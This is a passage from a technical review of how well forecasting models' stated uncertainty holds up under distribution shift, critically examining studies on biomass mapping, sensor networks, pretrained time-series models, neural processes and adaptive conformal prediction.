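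| Queensland | Moderate | 0.119 | −0.30 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.41 |
| Queensland | Disturbed | 0.107 | −0.38 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.11 |
| Ucayali | Stable | 0.149 | −0.04 | 0.91 | 1.11 | 1.30 |
| Ucayali | Moderate | 0.187 | −0.31 | 1.13 | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| Ucayali | Disturbed | 0.203 | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.40 | 1.70 |

In Guaviare and Queensland, the neural process's errors were no larger in disturbed tiles than in stable ones, so a constant σ would have done no harm there. Only Ucayali tests whether σ warns of larger errors, because errors there were 36% larger in disturbed tiles than in stable ones. The model overestimated biomass there by almost half a σ on average, and its residual deviation rose from 0.91 to 1.32, meaning it went from slightly too cautious to overconfident.

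Young and Keshav report coverage only for whole regions. If the residuals in disturbed Ucayali tiles were normally distributed, their mean of −0.46 and standard deviation of 1.32 would give coverage of about 52% at one σ and 85% at two. Heavy tails could make the one-σ coverage higher. The quantile random forest and XGBoost did worse on these tiles, with mean residuals of −1.00 and −0.94.

Young and Keshav interpret the deviation of 13.03 for XGBoost in disturbed Guaviare tiles to mean that the intervals are an order of magnitude too narrow. If every interval were 13 times too narrow and the errors were normal, one-σ coverage would be about 6%. Regional coverage is 71%, so a few extreme residuals are a more plausible explanation.

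### How the disturbance groups affect the result

The groups depend on the 2021 outcome, so the forecaster's dilemma applies. A tile whose shots happened to land on thinner forest in 2021 is more likely to count as disturbed, and even an ideal model would overestimate it. Young and Keshav answer that tiles typically have more than a thousand shots, so these chance differences should average out. This is a good defence for most tiles, but in 2022 a quarter of the Guaviare tiles had fewer than about 790 shots, and at least one had a single shot. Still, this selection effect can't explain why the other two methods were about twice as biased as the neural process on the same Ucayali tiles.

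A second problem with the grouping formula is that it uses years after the test year. Suppose a tile holds 100 tonnes per hectare until the end of 2020 and then permanently drops to 60. If the earlier and later years have equal weight, the expected value for 2021 is 80, so the shortfall is 25% and the tile counts as only moderately disturbed. A permanent loss has to exceed 46% for the tile to reach the most disturbed group. If the same loss happens at the start of 2022 instead, biomass in 2021 is above the expected value and the tile counts as stable. Tiles that gained biomass also count as stable, so the stable group is a poor control.

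### Whether the stated uncertainty rose

Young and Keshav explain the calibration by saying that "the model reports when" the assumption of an unchanging forest fails. Supporting this claim would require σ to be larger where the forest changed, but they do not report the average σ for each disturbance level.

Dividing the root mean squared error by the root mean square of the standardized residuals gives a rough estimate of σ. In Ucayali the estimate is 0.16 for stable tiles and 0.15 for disturbed ones, although the errors grew. In Guaviare it is 0.16 and 0.18, although the errors shrank. In Queensland both values are about 0.11. The estimate gives extra weight to predictions with large standardized residuals, so these small differences may mean nothing. But σ shows no sign of rising in Ucayali, the one region where it should have.

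The test is also easier than forecasting. The year 2021 lies between training years, so the context set can include shots taken after a clearing. Young and Keshav suggest that the model detects disagreement between shots taken before and after a disturbance, but a streaming forecaster has no later observations when it makes its first forecast affected by the disturbance.

The model also has satellite images from 2021 itself. Young and Keshav acknowledge that these images, rather than the dates, provide the main signal of change. A patch cleared in 2021 looks like land cleared in other years, and the model has learned how much biomass such land holds. The relation between image and biomass can therefore stay the same while the forest disappears. At station 7, the equivalent would be estimating a missing afternoon from readings on the days either side and a photograph of the flooded meadow.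 This method is useful for filling a gap, but it provides only weak evidence about an unannounced concept shift.

A harder version would train on 2019 and 2020 alone, predict 2021, and report σ and coverage for tiles grouped by independent records of clearing.

### Thin observations

An earlier study by Young and Keshav (2026), *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes*, fills gaps only in space, using shots from 2022, and makes a wider range of comparisons. The table gives results for Guaviare.

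| Method | Coverage, one σ | Coverage, two σ | Residual deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural process | 79.1% | 94.1% | 1.00 |
| Regression kriging | 79.4% | 94.1% | 0.98 |
| Quantile random forest | 77.2% | 91.4% | 1.14 |
| XGBoost | 65.2% | 90.0% | 1.41 |
| Ensemble with variance outputs | 71.4% | 90.5% | 1.76 |
| Network with dropout | 26.1% | 53.0% | 4.14 |
| Random forest, disagreement of trees | 19.1% | 39.8% | 6.96 |
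| Ensemble, disagreement only | 41.8% | 69.8% | 10.26 |

The dropout network switches off random units and uses the spread of repeated predictions as its σ. It and the two methods based only on disagreement leave out the scatter of the outcomes, so all three give intervals that are far too narrow. Regression kriging, which adds a Gaussian process to a random forest, is as well calibrated as the neural process, but slightly less accurate and slower.

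Young and Keshav attribute the neural process's advantage over the ensemble with variance outputs to its use of nearby shots. The quantile random forest's result weakens this explanation, because the forest doesn't condition on nearby shots either and performs nearly as well as the neural process. In a further experiment, removing the latent variable changed the residual deviation only from 1.03 to 1.05, so average calibration hardly depends on that variable.

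Models were trained separately for each of four other regions. The neural process's residual deviation was between 0.95 and 1.08 in three of them and 0.72 in the fourth, Hokkaido, Japan, where its intervals were too wide. XGBoost's deviation in Hokkaido averaged 7.7 but varied by 11.5 between runs, another sign that a few predictions determine the deviation.

The most direct evidence on sparse observations comes from a single tile in Guaviare. Young and Keshav divided it into blocks about 1 km wide and found a correlation of 0.43 between the sparsity of shots and the average σ. σ tended to be higher where there were fewer shots, but sparsity accounts for only about 18% of its variation between blocks. Dense forest may explain part of the correlation, because its biomass is harder to predict and the quality filter removes shots where the laser may not have reached the ground. Removing shots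 from a block and recomputing σ would show whether sparsity itself raises σ.

The Swiss temperature study, *Exploring Convolutional Neural Processes for Weather Downscaling*, is a counterexample. Its neural process estimates daily maximum temperatures on a 1 km grid from a much coarser one. The mean absolute error is only 1.31 °C, but the 90% intervals contain between 16.5% and 20% of outcomes. If the errors are normal, this means σ is six to eight times too small. The overconfidence got worse as the researcher removed input points, although σ still correlated informatively with the errors down to about a quarter of the grid. When the grid was replaced with readings from real stations, a kind of input absent from the training data, σ was uninformative at every density.

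The study attributes the overconfidence to training with a normal likelihood. That can't be the whole explanation, since Young and Keshav's models also output a normal distribution and are trained on its log score. An operator can't assume that σ will respond properly to missing stations just because a model is called a "neural process".

### Reconstructing a whole field from a few sensors

The network in *UQ-SHRED* (Gao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a complete field, such as sea-surface temperature at 44,219 points around the world, from the recent history of three sensors. It estimates the present state and does not forecast the next one.

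The network G receives the sensor history x together with a list of random numbers ε. Running it many times with new random numbers gives many possible fields, and their spread provides the intervals. Training minimizes the energy score, which extends the CRPS to many outcomes at once:

loss = E‖y − G(x, ε)‖ − ½ E‖G(x, ε) − G(x, ε′)‖.

The first term rewards fields close to the true field y, and the second rewards differences between fields from separate draws ε and ε′. Without the second term, the network could lower its loss by not using the random numbers. In a test on a simulated engine, the same network's 95% intervals had 56.5% coverage after training on squared error and 96.0% after training on the energy score.

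| Data | 50% intervals | 90% intervals | 95% intervals | 99% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-surface temperature, 3 sensors | 53.9% | 87.3% | 90.8% | 93.9% |
| Electrical activity in a mouse brain, 2 sensors | 50.6% | 86.6% | 91.3% | 95.5% |
| Solar activity, 3 sensors | 60.4% | 91.7% | 94.6% | 97.3% |
| Simulated turbulence, 3 sensors | 47.3% | 81.2% | 85.7% | 90.1% |

Coverage is quite good for so few sensors, but outcomes fall outside the widest intervals too often. For sea temperature, they fall outside the 99% intervals six times as often as they should. The ocean "sensors" are points in a gridded product interpolated from buoy, ship and satellite data, so their readings are cleaner than raw buoy readings. When Gao and colleagues added sensors, errors fell considerably but coverage of the 95% intervals improved little.

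Unlike the biomass study, the engine test includes the width of the intervals before and after a shift. Gao and colleagues trained on one simulated run of a detonation engine and tested on runs with different starting conditions. Errors were 24% higher for pressure and 30% higher for temperature on a run further from the training run than on one close to it. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell from 95.9% to 91.5%. The intervals widened by only 2%, from 0.556 to 0.569, so the stated uncertainty gave almost no warning of the larger errors.

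Even so, the average calibration error over five interval levels fell from 7.7 to 4.0 percentage points. The 50% intervals were much too wide on the closer run, where they contained 69.5% of outcomes, and larger forecast errors brought their coverage down to 56.9%. An ensemble of ten networks improved in the same way, from 13.4 to 7.0 points. The calibration error of a single network with a variance output rose from 3.8 to 18.1 points.

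Gao and colleagues attribute their method's robustness to learning the whole distribution instead of fitting a scale to the training run. The intervals' initial excess width is at least part of the reason. This width protects a user against moderate shifts, but it is unnecessary in familiar conditions and doesn't indicate when a shift has happened.

### When the sensors themselves fail

Seasonal change can raise a forecaster's error far more than missing sensors do. *OmniST* (Vashishtha, 2026) forecast fine-particle pollution at 37 stations in Delhi. Removing 15 stations raised the average error at the others by less than 1%, so a large jump in predictive uncertainty (σ) would have been a false alarm. Average errors were about 11 micrograms per cubic metre in July and August but 70 in November. Fixed-width intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes covered 76% over the test year and 50% late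 in that year.

Failures can also be confined to particular days. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty-Aware Virtual Sensing via Conformalized Neural Operators* (2025) reconstructs global maps of radiation dose. Its intervals contained every outcome on 7 January 2023 but only 1.24% of outcomes on 10 May.

In *When Sensors Fail*, Huang and Chang (2026) examined real outages in traffic and air-quality networks. They grouped forecasts by how many consecutive readings the sensor had missed at forecast time. Because this grouping uses only information available at that time, it avoids the forecaster's dilemma. Their 90% intervals extend a fixed multiple of the forecasting network's σ to each side, so they could have widened during an outage.

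| Network | Coverage, all scored forecasts | Coverage after more than 12 missing readings |
|---|---|---|
| Air quality, AQI-36 | 91.8% | 57.5% |
| Air quality, AQI-437 | 91.9% | 79.3% |
| Los Angeles traffic, METR-LA | 89.3% | 86.4% |

In the air-quality networks, which share some stations, the intervals have good coverage overall but fail badly during long outages, when σ does not widen them enough. Huang and Chang do not report the interval widths, so σ may have risen too little or not at all.

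An offline sensor usually fails to record the outcome too, so the traffic result is less reassuring than it looks. Of about 1.6 million forecasts issued during long outages, only 7.6% had an outcome to compare with. Coverage over all of them could be anywhere from 7% to 99%, depending on the unrecorded outcomes. In the valley, the operator could narrow that range by placing a portable sensor beside a failed station.

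Huang and Chang also ran 30 formal audits, which allow for errors that occur together across sensors and over time. Of these, 26 were inconclusive and four had no outcomes to score. They caution against treating an inconclusive audit as a pass.

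## Forecasting models tested on past time series

Unlike the biomass model, which estimated 2021 with the help of later observations, a forecaster in operation has only past data. Researchers can test a forecaster under this restriction by replaying a recorded series. They give it the values up to some moment and score its predictions against the values that followed. In such tests, the probabilities from recent pretrained models have been fairly accurate on average. However, most published scores combine calm periods with shifts, so they are weaker evidence of whether a model's uncertainty warns that its forecasts have become unreliable.

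### Replaying a record

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave each forecaster 128 or 512 past values and had it predict the next 64. They then moved the input window forward by one to eight steps and repeated this until the series ended. An operator could do the same with last year's readings from station 7.

Replaying a past time series tests a forecaster on real shifts, with their original size and timing, and the researcher can choose the forecast horizon that users need. But the record contains only one history. If coverage drops in February, a cold spell and a failing sensor may both have contributed, and the researcher can't rerun February without the cold spell to separate their effects.

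Replays can also give the forecaster information it would not have had at the time. Kamarthi, Kong and colleagues (2021) point out in *When in Doubt* that health agencies often publish influenza figures late and revise them several times. A replay that uses the final figures is therefore easier than real forecasting.

A pretrained model may also have been trained on the test series. Adler and colleagues chose datasets that, to their knowledge, were not in the training data of any of the five models, except for shop sales, which were in the training data of two. Even if the test series was excluded, other training series may contain information about the same period. For example, a model trained on other series from 2020 draws on data about the pandemic's effects that no forecaster had in January 2020.

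### Five pretrained models and two older methods

The five models are Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong. Their developers trained them on large collections of series from many fields, so a user can apply them to a new series without further training. Adler and colleagues compared them with ARIMA, a classical method that predicts from recent values and recent errors, and N-BEATS, a neural network that they trained on each dataset separately.

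Their main measure is the gap between the stated and observed shares of outcomes that fall below a forecast quantile, averaged over the nine quantile levels from 10% to 90%. The table gives this gap in percentage points, with the range across the five pretrained models.

| Data | Reach of 64 steps | Pretrained models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews | 64 hours | 1.2–1.5 | 6.1 | 17.6 |
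| Shop sales | 64 days | 3.1–5.2 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Glucose levels | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3.1–5.0 | 9.2 | 14.1 |
| Heart rate | 64 seconds | 4.8–7.7 | 12.1 | 20.4 |
| Crime reports in New York | 64 days | 1.4–3.5 | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| US patents | 5 years 4 months | 15.4–25.9 | 24.2 | 24.7 |

On every dataset except patents, all five pretrained models were better calibrated than both older methods. They were also not consistently overconfident or underconfident. Adler and colleagues measured this with the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals, which should contain 50% of outcomes on average. Excluding patents, the pretrained models' intervals came within about 6 percentage points of that figure, except YingLong's on heart rate, which contained 10.5 points too few. Adler and colleagues suggest the models are well calibrated because they train on a loss that rewards accurate quantiles.

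However, a signed average can hide large errors. On patents, Chronos-Bolt's intervals contained only 2.8 points fewer outcomes than they should have, but its quantiles were off by 17.6 points. The patent results also rest on less evidence than the count of 10,956 forecasts suggests, because the test data cover 132 months, long enough for only two 64-month forecasts that don't overlap.

The comparison with ARIMA needs caution. Adler and colleagues also tested all the methods on normally distributed random noise, which ARIMA can represent exactly, and its intervals were still twice as wide as they should have been. Doubling the width of a correct normal interval would raise average coverage from 50% to about 75%, and ARIMA's was 74%. The excess width therefore probably comes from how the intervals were calculated, not from ARIMA itself. N-BEATS is the more informative baseline, although Adler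 and colleagues chose its settings by its loss on the training data, which can favour settings that overfit.

### Output format and long horizons

All five models output quantiles directly. To test whether the output format matters, Adler and colleagues kept the body of each model and trained new output layers. Quantiles, a Student's t distribution and a mixture of several distributions gave similar calibration. A normal distribution gave clearly worse calibration, with intervals that were too wide.

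Heavy-tailed errors are a likely reason. A normal distribution must widen to allow for a few very large errors, so its central intervals contain too many of the ordinary ones. This probably happened with the biomass model in Guaviare. An operator who uses a neural process with a normal output should therefore check several interval levels before attributing poor coverage to a shift.

Many of these models predict a limited number of steps at once, so for longer forecasts they add their own predictions to the context and continue from there. Suppose a model for station 7 predicts 64 steps at a time, or almost 11 hours. If it adds only its median forecast to the context, it treats those values as actual readings, and its forecast for the next 64 steps doesn't account for the uncertainty in the first 64.

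Adler and colleagues tested two remedies on forecasts of 256 steps. In the first, called branching, the model continues separately from each predicted quantile, and in the second, it continues from 100 randomly drawn trajectories. Every model that reused its own predictions was still overconfident. With branching and blocks of 16 or 32 steps, the share of outcomes that fell inside the prediction intervals was often over 15 percentage points too low. Calibration was better with random trajectories and with longer blocks. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast 256 steps without reusing their predictions, also tended to be better calibrated.

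### A less favourable evaluation

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tests 14 pretrained models on 55 dataset configurations and concludes that miscalibration is widespread. The table shows eight of the models, with errors in percentage points. Errors at different horizons can cancel out in the pooled error, but not in the horizon-wise error.

| Model | Output format | Pooled error | Horizon-wise error |
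|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | Mixture of distributions | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| TiRex | Quantiles | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | Quantiles | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| TabPFN-TS | Probabilities of value ranges | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| Chronos-2 | Quantiles | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Quantiles | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | Probabilities of values, sampled step by step | 10.2 | 12.4 |
| Sundial | Sampled trajectories | 14.7 | 16.8 |

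The two studies have very similar results where they measure the same thing. Both test TiRex and Chronos-Bolt, whose pooled errors average 5.6 and 5.8 points over the six datasets of Adler and colleagues, slightly higher than the 5.0 and 5.1 here. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from the stricter horizon-wise measure and the choice of models.

Sundial and Chronos-T5, which were not part of the earlier study, are by far the worst calibrated. Sundial's 80% intervals contain only 40% of outcomes. Chronos-T5 has about twice the pooled error of its relative Chronos-Bolt, which predicts quantiles directly. Output format can't explain all the differences, because errors among the four quantile models in the table range from 5.0 to 7.4 points. Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 500 hardly changed the errors, so drawing too few samples isn't the explanation either.

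In both studies, calibration gets worse at longer horizons. On 21 configurations with several forecast lengths, the horizon-wise error grew from 7.3 points for forecasts averaging 49 steps to 14.4 points for forecasts averaging 737 steps.

In forecasts of hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, Moirai-Small had a coverage error of only 0.8 points when pooled over the 48-hour forecast. But its coverage rose and fell with the time of day, and errors of up to 38 points cancelled out in the pooled figure. A low pooled error therefore doesn't mean that coverage is accurate for a driver who always leaves at the same hour.

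Errors in high and low predictions can also cancel out in overall coverage. About a quarter of outcomes fell below Moirai-Small's 10% quantile when it predicted peaks in air pollution, but only 2% did when it predicted low pollution. Several other models' forecasts were also too extreme in both directions. This comparison groups forecasts by what the model predicted, so it avoids the forecaster's dilemma. In the valley, the same pattern would mean that forecasts of unusual cold were typically too cold, even if coverage over the whole winter was right.

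### Calibration during periods of shift

Adler and colleagues did not score periods of shift separately, and they list the effect of distribution shift as future work. Such periods could be scored separately in their data, because the test periods for reviews (February 2020 to June 2021) and crime reports (2015 to 2023) both include the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

The pretrained models had their smallest errors on these two datasets, but this doesn't show that they coped with the pandemic. The crime test covers 3,287 days, or about nine years. If every outcome had fallen below every stated quantile for two months, the observed shares would have differed from the stated levels by 50 percentage points on average in those months, but this would have changed the average over the full test by less than one point.

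*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* does not report separate scores for shifts either, but its results contain an indirect sign of them. It corrects the stated quantiles using a fifth of the forecasts and measures the error on the rest. Correcting with the earliest fifth reduced the pooled error by 37%, while using a random fifth reduced it by 67%. If miscalibration had stayed the same over time, the two should have worked about equally well.

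Some of this difference would appear even without a lasting shift, because errors close together in time tend to be alike, and a random sample includes forecasts made right before and after the test forecasts. The difference also doesn't show whether the intervals widened when conditions changed. The 37% figure is more relevant to an operator, because a correction for next winter can use only past data.

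### Neural processes for influenza and electricity demand

Kamarthi and colleagues built EpiFNP, an early adaptation of neural processes to time series, to forecast influenza-like illness in the United States one to four weeks ahead. It compares the current season with past ones in three steps:

1. A network turns the season so far, and each complete past season, into a list of numbers u. Each list is partly random, to represent uncertainty about the encoding.
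2. The model links the current season to past season j with probability exp(−γ‖u − uⱼ‖²), where γ sets how quickly the probability falls with the distance between the two lists.
3. The linked seasons determine the distribution of a latent variable. A decoder combines this variable with a summary of all past seasons and the current season's own list, and outputs a mean and a variance.

If the current season resembles no past season, EpiFNP will probably link it to none of them, and the latent variable returns to a standard normal distribution. This imitates a Gaussian process, whose variance returns to its prior value far from the data. However, EpiFNP's decoder must learn to output a large variance in that case, and training may include few such cases because the complete version of each training season is among the past seasons available for comparison.

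In the 2019/20 season, COVID-19, which has symptoms similar to influenza, produced an unusual third peak in reported illness. Kamarthi and colleagues show that EpiFNP's 95% intervals contained the entire observed curve, while those of the other methods did not. This is encouraging evidence from an actual shift, but it is only one episode. Intervals that are always wide would also have contained the peak, so one would need to compare their width with that in ordinary seasons to tell whether EpiFNP's uncertainty rose with the shift. Kamarthi and colleagues also report that, overall, EpiFNP was up to 2.4 times better calibrated than competing models.

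Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Load Forecasting under Climate Change*, used a neural process called AdaCNP to forecast electricity demand for the next 24 hours. In a plain average over the context, a few relevant extreme days can get lost among hundreds of normal ones, so AdaCNP gives more weight to the days that resemble the one it has to predict. If sᵢ is the similarity score of context day i, its weight is

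wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ),

where the temperature τ controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the most similar days.

These weights show which days are most similar but not whether any of them is similar enough. With τ = 1, scores of 5, 4 and 3 give weights of 67%, 24% and 9%, and so do scores of −5, −6 and −7. If the day ahead resembles nothing in the context, the weighted average does not directly show this. The decoder also receives the new day's inputs, such as the temperature forecast, so σ can still rise, but only if the decoder learned during training to raise it in such cases.

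Hu and colleagues tested AdaCNP on two sets of North American records, PJM and ISO-NE, with a focus on extreme days. They called a day extreme if the shape and size of its demand curve differed unusually strongly from those of the seven days before and after it. This definition depends on the outcome, so the forecaster's dilemma applies. It also doesn't reliably identify extreme weather, since a public holiday might qualify and a day in the middle of a two-week heat wave might not.

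AdaCNP had the best scores, but by small margins. Its mean squared error was 4% lower than that of an ordinary conditional neural process on PJM and about 9% lower on ISO-NE. In their summary, Hu and colleagues report a 22% improvement over the strongest baseline, which does not match these results.

The published AdaCNP results include neither coverage nor σ, but the scores allow a rough check of whether σ was the right size. On PJM, AdaCNP's typical error was 0.097 in the study's units. A constant σ of 0.097 would give an average log-likelihood of 0.91, close to AdaCNP's 0.92, so its σ was probably about right on average. On ISO-NE, the typical error was 0.032. A constant σ of that size would give an average log-likelihood of 2.03, but AdaCNP reached only 1.33. If the error and the log-likelihood were computed on the same scale, its σ on ISO-NE was either much too large or much too small.

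Hu and colleagues don't compare σ on extreme days with σ on normal days, so even if it is the right size on extreme days, we can't tell whether it rose. They also praise AdaCNP for its narrow intervals on three extreme days and criticize the other methods for wider ones. If forecasts are less accurate on such days, an operator would want the intervals to widen.

### A gate that decides when to trust memory

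*When to Trust Memory* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents REMIND, a model that forecasts river flow, traffic and energy data at many locations, predicting 12 steps from the previous 12. REMIND searches its records for past situations that resemble the present one, checks what followed them, and makes the quality of the match part of the forecast.

REMIND computes two signals from the search. The first is similarity, exp(−d/τ), where d is the distance between the present readings and the remembered ones. Unlike AdaCNP's weights, it approaches zero if nothing in memory is close. The second is dispersion, the variance among the outcomes that followed the remembered situations. Dispersion is low if ten similar afternoons at station 7 all led to mild evenings, but high if half led to frost, however similar the afternoons were.

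The model then makes two forecasts. The memory branch adjusts the remembered outcomes and averages them. The deviation branch predicts from the present readings and uses their difference from the remembered ones as a correction. A small network, the gate, takes the similarity, the dispersion and a summary of that difference, and outputs a weight g between 0 and 1 for the memory branch. Training encourages a higher g when similarity is high and a lower g when dispersion is high. The variance of the combined forecast is

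σ² = g σ²_mem + (1 − g) σ²_dev + g(1 − g)(μ_mem − μ_dev)²,

where μ_mem and σ_mem describe the memory branch and μ_dev and σ_dev the deviation branch.

The last term raises σ when the branches disagree, but its effect depends on g. Suppose the memory branch predicts −2 °C and the deviation branch −6 °C, each with a standard deviation of 1 °C. If g is 0.5, the combined σ is 2.2 °C. If an unfamiliar situation lowers g to 0.05, σ is only 1.3 °C. The disagreement adds most to σ when g is near 0.5 and almost nothing under the most severe shifts. In those cases, a warning depends on σ_dev, which a network has to extrapolate to unfamiliar inputs.

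Lv and colleagues show that the gate works as intended. They took the third of the energy test data with the highest similarity and split it into groups by dispersion.

| Dispersion | Average g | Mean absolute error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.91 | 1.35 | 0.0780 |
| Medium | 0.66 | 1.52 | 0.0875 |
| High | 0.38 | 1.78 | 0.0994 |

Among situations that closely resembled something in memory, the error was 32% higher when dispersion was high than when it was low. Dispersion can be measured before the outcome is known, so it could serve as an advance warning on its own. In a separate analysis of river data, Lv and colleagues found that remembered outcomes were also further from the actual outcomes when similarity was low or dispersion was high.

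Neither result shows whether REMIND's own σ rises enough. The CRPS in the table grew by 27%, but CRPS is a poor guide to this. For a normal forecast that starts out calibrated, a 32% increase in error raises the CRPS by 32% if σ rises in proportion and by 34% if σ stays the same. Lv and colleagues also grouped the energy samples by their distance from the training data. The memory branch did better under mild shifts and the deviation branch under strong ones, and the gate shifted its weight accordingly. Lv and colleagues again measured error and CRPS but not interval coverage.

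REMIND's signals would also not detect the start of a concept shift. On the first day after the meadow floods, the readings up to noon may look like those of many dry days that all led to warm afternoons. Similarity is then high and dispersion low, so the gate relies on memory even though memory is now wrong. Dispersion rises only once the records include some of the cooler afternoons after the flood.

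## Updating intervals and raising alarms from observed errors

When the meadow floods, the first cool afternoons are evidence that the forecaster is wrong, whatever its σ. An operator can use such errors to widen later intervals until they contain enough outcomes again, or to raise an alarm once misses become too frequent to be chance. Neither helps with forecasts issued before the errors were observed.

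To keep the arithmetic simple, we first assume that station 7 forecasts only ten minutes ahead, so each outcome arrives before the next forecast.

### Adjusting the interval after each hit or miss

Split conformal prediction takes its interval width from a record of past errors, and its guarantee fails when the errors change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the record but continually adjust which quantile of it sets the width. Let α be the target miss rate and αₜ the working level at step t. The interval is μ ± Q(1 − αₜ), where Q(p) is the p-quantile of the recorded error sizes. Once the outcome arrives, errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and

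αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is the step size.

With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, each miss lowers the level by 0.045 and each hit raises it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when one outcome in ten is a miss. Starting from 0.1, a first miss lowers the level to 0.055, and the interval extends to the 94.5% quantile of the recorded errors. A second miss in a row lowers the level to 0.01, and the interval extends to the 99% quantile. A third lowers it to −0.035, and the interval becomes infinite because no recorded error is large enough for a level below zero. An infinite interval always contains the outcome, so the next seven outcomes are hits and bring the level back to zero, where the interval extends to the largest recorded error. The level needs another 20 hits to return to 0.1.

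The method guarantees long-run coverage without any assumption about the data. The proof takes three steps:

1. The level can't fall below −γ. Once it is negative, the next interval is infinite, the outcome is a hit and the level rises. For the same reason it can't exceed 1 + γ, because above 1 the interval is empty and the next outcome is a miss.
2. Adding up all the updates gives αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ × (αt − number of misses so far).
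3. The left side can't be larger in size than max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ, so neither can the right side.

Dividing by γT, after T forecasts,

|observed miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

In the example the bound is 19/T, so after 1,000 forecasts the miss rate must lie between 8.1% and 11.9%. A smaller step size γ gives a weaker bound. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès use in their experiments, the bound is 181/T, which guarantees very little in the first week at station 7. But a large γ makes the width unstable in normal times. Their theory suggests a step size proportional to the square root of how fast the ideal level changes, so a stream that drifts four times as fast needs a step size twice as large.

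Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. They show results for four on which a fixed level had clearly failed, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage over 500-day windows varied around 90% by no more than chance would produce. This is good evidence about coverage over two years, but not about the first week of the crisis, because ten misses in a row would lower a 500-day average by only about two percentage points.

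### What long-run coverage permits

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual one because coverage holds only on average over the stream.

Suppose the record contains only summer errors, the largest of which is 3 °C, and every December error is larger. When the level is zero, the interval extends 3 °C either side of the forecast and misses the outcome. The level then drops to −0.045, and the next nine intervals are infinite, which brings the level back to zero before the next miss. Coverage is exactly 90% because one interval in ten misses, but only the infinite intervals contain the outcome.

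In the other example, a still night produces 80 hits in a row, and the level climbs from 0.1 to 0.5. The nominal 90% interval now extends only to the median recorded error. If a storm then causes large errors, the level falls below zero only after 12 straight misses. The miss rate over all 92 forecasts is 13%, close to the target, but all the misses came in the storm.

Replacing old errors in the record with recent ones reduces both problems. Vashishtha combined a rolling record with the adaptive level for the Delhi pollution forecasts and found that this combination maintained the target most reliably over time, though with wider intervals. The extra width is unavoidable if the errors have grown.

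An interval widens only after misses, so it may be narrow again by the next shift. After the three misses above, it takes 27 hits to restore the ordinary width, which is four and a half hours at station 7. If the first hard frost comes a week later, the first forecast during the frost gets an ordinary interval, however unfamiliar the inputs are. If a brief sensor fault caused the three misses, the operator gets more than an hour of unnecessary infinite intervals.

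Li and Rodríguez (2025), in *Neural Conformal Control for Time Series Forecasting*, argue that methods adapting intervals only through observed coverage errors can overlook other patterns, such as recurring trends in error size. Their method uses a neural network to predict the interval's width from past errors and other data. They also point out that guaranteeing coverage at every step would require infinitely wide intervals. When an operator adjusts several intervals separately, the 50% interval can end up wider than the 90% one. In their experiments, the share of cases with consistent sets of intervals was as low as 0% for some methods.

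### Betting against the intervals

An operator who wants an alarm needs a rule for deciding when misses are too frequent to be chance. A sequential betting test works for this, even when it is checked after every forecast. An ordinary significance test checked that often will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing is wrong.

The operator starts with an evidence value of 1 and, in effect, bets that the 90% intervals really miss 40% of the time. After each outcome, the value is multiplied by the outcome's probability under a 40% miss rate divided by its probability under a 10% miss rate:

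- A miss multiplies the evidence by 0.4 / 0.1 = 4.
- A hit multiplies it by 0.6 / 0.9 = 2/3.

If the intervals are correct, the average factor is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the bet is fair and the evidence does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, a fair or unfavourable bet of this kind that starts at 1 has a probability of at most 1/c of ever reaching a value c. To see why, suppose the operator raises an alarm and stops as soon as the evidence reaches 20. A fair bet can't have an average final value above 1, and the runs that stop contribute at least 20 times their probability to that average. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 1/20, or 5%, however long the test runs.

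If the first three forecasts miss, the evidence rises to 4, 16 and then 64, which passes the threshold. If the first three hit and the next three miss, the evidence reaches only 19, so a fourth miss is needed. If the true miss rate is 40% from the start, the alarm takes about a dozen forecasts on average.

A long calm period makes this test very slow to raise an alarm. After 100 forecasts with exactly ten misses, the evidence has fallen to about 0.00000000015, and it would take 19 misses in a row to reach 20. The usual remedy is to reset the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1. A test that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm, so the guarantee becomes an average wait of at least c forecasts before a false alarm, where c is the alarm threshold. To allow no more than about one false alarm a month at station 7, the operator would set c to 4,320, the number of forecasts in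 30 days. Starting from 1, the evidence passes this threshold after seven straight misses. With a 40% miss rate, the alarm takes roughly 27 forecasts, or four and a half hours.

The size of the bet matters too. If the true miss rate rises only to 20%, a bet on 40% tends to lose, and the test may never raise an alarm. With a bet on 20%, the evidence doubles after a miss and is multiplied by 8/9 after a hit, so at that miss rate it reaches 20 in about 75 forecasts on average. An operator who doesn't know what miss rate to expect can start several bets at the same time and average their evidence, and the average is still a fair bet.

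### Conditions, late outcomes and long horizons

Ville's inequality applies only if the probability of a miss is at most 10% for every forecast, given everything known when the bet is placed. A 10% miss rate over the year is not enough. If misses cluster in storms, the test can raise alarms much more often than the inequality's bound. These alarms are useful because the intervals are too narrow in storms, but they don't prove that anything has changed.

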